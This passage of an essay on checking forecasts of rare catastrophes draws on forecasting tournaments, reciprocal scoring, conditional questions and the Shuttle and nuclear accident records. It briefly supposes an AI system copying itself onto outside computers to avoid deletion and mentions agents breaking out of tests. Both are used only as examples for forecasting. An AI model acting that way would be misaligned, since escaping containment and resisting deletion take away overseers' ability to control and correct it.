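After *N* questions, the total advantage has a mean of *Ne*²/4 and a standard deviation of *e*√*N*/2. If the total follows a bell curve, it has a 95 per cent chance of being above zero when its mean is 1.645 standard deviations. That requires

*N* = 4 × 1.645²/*e*² = 10.8/*e*².

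With a floor of 1 per cent, this comes to about 108,000 questions instead of a hundred million. The reduction is even greater with the Brier score. Its average advantage is *e*³/3 and its variance is about *e*⁴/3, so the test takes 8.1/*e*² questions, or about 81,000, instead of a trillion.

Only about one in a hundred of those 108,000 questions has a true probability below 1 per cent, and the others don't affect the comparison. If the organisers ask only about such rare events, the bell curve implies that about 1,100 questions are enough. That estimate is slightly too low, because the bell curve is less accurate when only five or six of the events are expected to happen. A more exact calculation gives the perfect forecaster a 93 per cent chance of being ahead after 1,100 questions, and a 95 per cent chance after about 1,400.

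Gross exaggeration is easier to catch. Suppose someone gives 1 per cent to each of 300 independent events that really have a one-in-a-million chance. Almost certainly, none of them will happen. If 1 per cent were right, the chance that none would happen would be only 5 per cent, by the same rule of three that applies to tests of AI models. It would be much harder to show that an estimate of one in a million is wrong when the truth is one in a billion, because even among a hundred thousand such events, probably none would happen in either case.

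A tournament could detect overestimation of rare events, but it would have to be unusually large. Because nobody knows the true probabilities beforehand, the organisers would have to choose questions about events that merely seem very unlikely. The events would also have to be independent. A thousand people's forecasts about one possible war can be checked against only one outcome. For this reason, Friedman and colleagues treated their 888,328 forecasts as evidence from only 380 questions, which had taken four years to collect.

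### Do forecasters know 2 per cent from 7?

Those forecasts came from the Good Judgment Project, a series of tournaments on world politics that ran from 2011 to 2015. Each year the project named the top 2 per cent of its participants superforecasters. Friedman and colleagues tested whether the fine detail in people's probabilities contained any information by rounding the forecasts and checking whether the scores got worse.

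In one test, researchers divided the scale into seven equal bands and replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its band, so every forecast from 0 to 14 per cent became about 7 per cent. Rounding superforecasters' forecasts in this lowest band made their Brier score 86 per cent worse on average, and 32 per cent worse for the median question. The superforecasters evidently had good reasons for saying 1 or 2 per cent instead of 7.

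Across the whole group of forecasters, rounding the lowest forecasts made the average Brier score about 3 per cent worse but slightly improved the median. Under the log rule, it improved both the average and the median. Many ordinary forecasters seem to have been too confident that unlikely things wouldn't happen, so rounding up helped them.

These percentages make the differences in accuracy look larger than they are, because the original scores were tiny. If an event has a 1 per cent chance and a forecaster says so, her expected Brier score is 0.0099. If she says 7.1 per cent instead, her expected score is 0.0137, which is 38 per cent worse but less than 0.004 higher. Still, the difference between a 5 per cent chance and a 2 per cent chance can matter a great deal for policy, as Friedman pointed out in comments published by the US Holocaust Memorial Museum. He said that forecasters generally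 gained most from precision when they described very small probabilities.

This is good evidence of skill at small probabilities, but not at the very small ones that people often give for an AI catastrophe. The lowest band went up to 14 per cent, and the researchers didn't report separate results for forecasts below 5 or 1 per cent. People made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed. Superforecasters might be excellent at telling a 2 per cent chance of a coup this spring from a 7 per cent chance, and still be unable to tell a 0.1 per cent chance of a catastrophe this century from a 1 per cent chance.

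Other research has found that people tend to overestimate the probability of rare events. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* describes one likely reason, called the end-of-scale effect. If the true probability is 0.1 per cent, someone can easily estimate 3 per cent by mistake, but can't estimate less than zero. Averaging many people's estimates doesn't remove this bias, because most of their errors are in the same direction. Concluding from this that people overestimate the risk from AI would be circular, because it assumes that an AI catastrophe is rare, which is what people disagree about.

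### The answers so far

Of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament on existential risks, 38 had answers by mid-2025. Four of these were about progress in AI, and the Forecasting Research Institute reported the average probability that each group had assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
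| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If we multiply down the columns, the experts gave this combination of outcomes about 65 times the probability that the superforecasters did. That would be strong evidence if the four tests were independent, but they all mostly measure how fast language models improved. Someone who was right about that would probably do well on all four.

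The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on climate technology, where they also expected faster progress. Their median forecast for the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $3.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters' was $4.50. The actual price was $7.50. The experts also expected machines to capture 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. Perhaps experts expect rapid progress in whatever they study, which happened to be right for AI. This would help explain why they were no more accurate than the superforecasters overall.

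Both groups did much better than members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple formulas, one predicting no change and the other continuing the existing trend. The institute explained that many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or about things that change slowly. Forecasting that nothing will happen is very accurate in most years, though it gives no warning of the exceptions. The median of the participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but no better than extending the trend.

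The institute had hoped to learn whether the more accurate participants were more or less worried about the long run, but the correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of the various long-term risks were all close to zero. The results so far therefore give no reason to favour either side's estimate for 2100. This may change, because only 38 questions have answers and more will be answered in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1 per cent chance and the experts 9 per cent.

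Even a much larger set of answers wouldn't show whether forecasting skill transfers to AI catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagined someone with an excellent record of predicting elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. The announcement shouldn't make anyone more worried about aliens, because predicting elections is so unlike predicting a landing. A tournament with 1,400 questions about rare events would have a similar weakness. Its questions would probably be about things like dam failures, coups and epidemics, for which past rates exist, and the winners might just be the people who were best at looking up those rates. They would have shown that they can handle small probabilities, which no one has shown so far, but the tournament wouldn't test whether they understand how an AI system might escape human control.

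### Predicting the other forecasters

Researchers can't pay people now for accuracy about 2100, so the 2022 tournament rewarded forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) had proposed this method, which divides forecasters with good records into two separate groups and rewards each person for coming close to the other group's median. A forecaster who expects the other group to work hard and be roughly right has a best strategy of trying to find the right answer herself.

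The reward could also lead everyone to the same lazy answer. Suppose three people predict how many people will die in pandemics over the next century, and they win a prize only if they all agree. They would say zero with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, and 500 million after careful work. Agreeing on any of these answers wins the prize, so nobody gains by being the only one to change. But if everyone knows that one of the three always does the careful work, and that careful work leads to the same answer whoever does it, the others have to do it too to win.

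Karger and colleagues tested the reciprocal method on 1,284 people, who answered ten questions about things like oil prices, the weather and COVID-19 cases later that month. One group competed for prizes based on Brier scores, another competed to match the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a third entered a random draw for the prizes. The first two groups were equally accurate, and both did better than the third. On another measure, which also took account of how uncertain people said they were, the group matching the panel did slightly worse than the Brier group but better than the random-draw group.

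In August 2020 the researchers used the method to estimate how many American lives various policies would save during the pandemic. Two teams that had no contact with each other ranked 13 policies in a very similar order. But their combined median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 American deaths from COVID-19, and the actual number was just under 379,000. For 2021, the forecast was about 110,000 deaths, and there had been almost 317,000 by late September. Independent teams can agree closely and still make the same mistake, which the reciprocal method doesn't penalise.

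The researchers identified several ways to exploit or defeat the method. For example, friends on different teams could agree on their answers, or someone who knew an important fact might ignore it because she expected the other team not to know it. They suggested using large teams to reduce the second problem. If each of 50 people has an independent 10 per cent chance of finding the fact, the chance that none of them will is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent. Of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey afterwards, 12 said they had always reported exactly what they believed, and seven said they sometimes hadn't. Those seven estimated that their answers had differed from their beliefs by an average of 15 per cent.

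Narayanan and Kapoor accept that reciprocal scoring worked in these settings, but doubt that it will work for AI. The method assumes that people get closer to the truth by working harder, and they think there is too little evidence about AI catastrophes for that. The medians from the 2022 tournament are also public now, so someone who wants to match the other forecasters could adjust those figures slightly without thinking about AI at all. Estimates might then converge over several tournaments, which would look like progress.

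### Questions with conditions

Another way to avoid waiting until 2100 is to connect the distant question to a nearer one. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that, by 2030, an AI system will copy itself onto outside computers and avoid deletion for a month. She puts the risk of catastrophe this century at 10 per cent if this happens and 2 per cent if it doesn't. Her overall estimate should be 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2, or 4 per cent. In 2030, others can see whether this happened and ask her to move to 10 or 2 per cent, as she said she would.

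The 22 people in the Forecasting Research Institute's later project on AI risk looked for questions of this sort that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. This is a good way to find out what people disagree about, and it makes it harder for them to explain away bad news. But the outcome in 2030 can test only the forecaster's 25 per cent, not whether 10 and 2 per cent were the right estimates, and most of the disagreement about AI is over numbers like those.

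Conditional forecasts can also mislead about the effects of policies. Karger and colleagues gave the example of a forecaster who is certain that a mask mandate would save lives. She may still forecast more deaths with a mandate than without one, because governments are more likely to order masks when a pandemic is severe.

The same thing could happen with an AI safety law. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that AI is very dangerous. Without the law, the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent if AI is very dangerous and 1 per cent if it isn't. The law would halve the risk in either case. But if AI is very dangerous, alarming incidents give the law an 80 per cent chance of passing, compared with 10 per cent if it isn't. AI is then very dangerous in two thirds of the cases in which the law passes, so the average risk in those cases is 2/3 × 10 + 1/3 × 0.5, or about 6.8 per cent. In the cases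 in which the law doesn't pass, the average risk is about 2 per cent. A minister who saw only these two averages might conclude that the law more than triples the risk.

Karger and colleagues' solution is to ask what would happen if a government introduced the policy immediately and everything else stayed the same. That is the right question for a minister, but nobody can observe the answer, because the government either introduces the policy or doesn't. The researchers therefore had to use reciprocal scoring instead.

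### The Space Shuttle

Engineers sometimes estimate the probability of a disaster before it happens, then run the machine often enough to check the estimate. After the Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The higher figures came from working engineers and the very low ones from NASA's management. He pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

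The Shuttles flew 135 times before they retired in 2011, and NASA lost two of them. If the chance of a loss on each flight was 1 in 100, the probability of exactly two losses was about 24 per cent. If it was 1 in 100,000, the probability was less than one in a million. Two losses were therefore about 260,000 times as likely under the engineers' figure of 1 in 100 as under 1 in 100,000.

This comparison is a little unfair to the managers, because Feynman collected the estimates after everyone knew about *Challenger*. But the shuttle flew 110 more times, and *Columbia* was lost on one of those flights in 2003. The probability of exactly one loss in 110 flights is 37 per cent at the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 per flight, and about 0.1 per cent at the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000. The later flights alone therefore favour the engineers' estimate by more than 300 to 1.

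The managers chose to disregard evidence the engineers had from earlier flights. A safety officer had studied nearly 2,900 rocket flights and found that 121 had failed, or about 1 in 24. Many of those were early flights of new designs, so Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature rockets. With special care the rate might fall below 1 in 100, but he doubted that anyone could achieve 1 in 1,000 with the technology of the time. NASA replied that crewed flights were different and that it relied on "engineering judgment" for them, but the engineers themselves judged failure a thousand times more likely than the managers did.

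The engineers also disagreed with one another, so we can't always trust their estimates either. For the chance that the Shuttle's main engines would cause a flight to fail, engineers at the manufacturer said 1 in 10,000, engineers at NASA's Marshall centre said 1 in 300, and an independent consultant said 1 or 2 in 100. The flight record can't show which estimate was right. No engine failure destroyed a Shuttle in 135 flights, but by the rule of three this shows only that the chance was probably below 3/135, or 2.2 per cent.

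Feynman also criticised a mathematical model of the booster rockets' rubber seals, one of which failed on *Challenger*. The seals weren't designed to erode, but hot gas had eroded some of them on earlier flights. Because the erosion had gone only a third of the way to the depth at which a seal failed in an experiment, officials claimed a safety factor of three. The model was a curve fitted to data, and some of the measurements were twice what it predicted. In effect, officials had used precursors of a disaster as evidence that it wouldn't happen. AI developers could make the same mistake if they were reassured by incidents in which agents broke out of a test and did little harm.

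### Damaged reactor cores

Nuclear engineers use formal risk models to calculate how often a reactor core will be damaged, and these calculations can be tested against the record of accidents. Regulators have commonly expected the calculated rate to be below 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year, and guidelines for new plants in India suggest a rate below 1 in 100,000. In *Estimating the Frequency of Nuclear Accidents* (2016), the physicist Suvrat Raju compared such predictions with the accident record and concluded that the record rules out the industry's analyses at a very high level of confidence.

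Eight accidents with core damage had occurred in a little over 15,000 reactor-years, or about one per 1,900 reactor-years. At a rate of one per 10,000, we would expect 1.5 accidents, and the chance of eight or more is about 1 in 6,000. At one per 100,000, the chance is less than 1 in 100 billion. These calculations assume that the accidents were independent, but three of them were meltdowns at Fukushima in 2011 after the same tsunami. Even if we count those three as one accident, for a total of six, the chance of six or more at a rate of one per 10,000 is about 1 in 220.

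Pooling the whole record may overstate the risk from modern plants. Scientists for Global Responsibility's *Statistically assessing of the risks of commercial nuclear energy* describes an analysis in which nuclear accidents and incidents costing more than $20 million became much less frequent after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, then continued at a fairly constant rate. The predictions for new designs also concern reactors that have had little time to fail. Raju argued that the conclusion holds for any reasonable assumption about how safety has varied over time and between regions, and that the industry's position on who should pay for accidents suggests it agrees. If a $100 billion accident really had a one-in-a-million chance each year, covering the expected loss would cost only $100,000 a year, and a manufacturer would have little reason to avoid liability.

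The models were wrong in the direction we would expect from Ord and colleagues' argument about model error. The American precursor programme's estimates fit the record better. Its analysts start from failures that have happened, so they don't have to imagine how the accident begins.

Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), in a report for the US nuclear regulator, wrote that data from accidents such as Fukushima naturally raise questions about the need for such models. But an operator can't use a count of eight accidents to decide whether to buy another generator or build a higher sea wall. A model may still help with that choice even if it underestimates the probability of every danger by a factor of ten.

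Both engineering examples became famous because of accidents, which are more likely to reveal estimates that were too low than estimates that were too high. We therefore can't infer from them that official estimates are usually too optimistic, or apply a standard correction to an AI company's figure. It also took repeated trials to expose the error in both cases. NASA could lose a Shuttle, investigate and fly again, and the world's other reactors kept running after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, but an existential catastrophe would allow no second trial.
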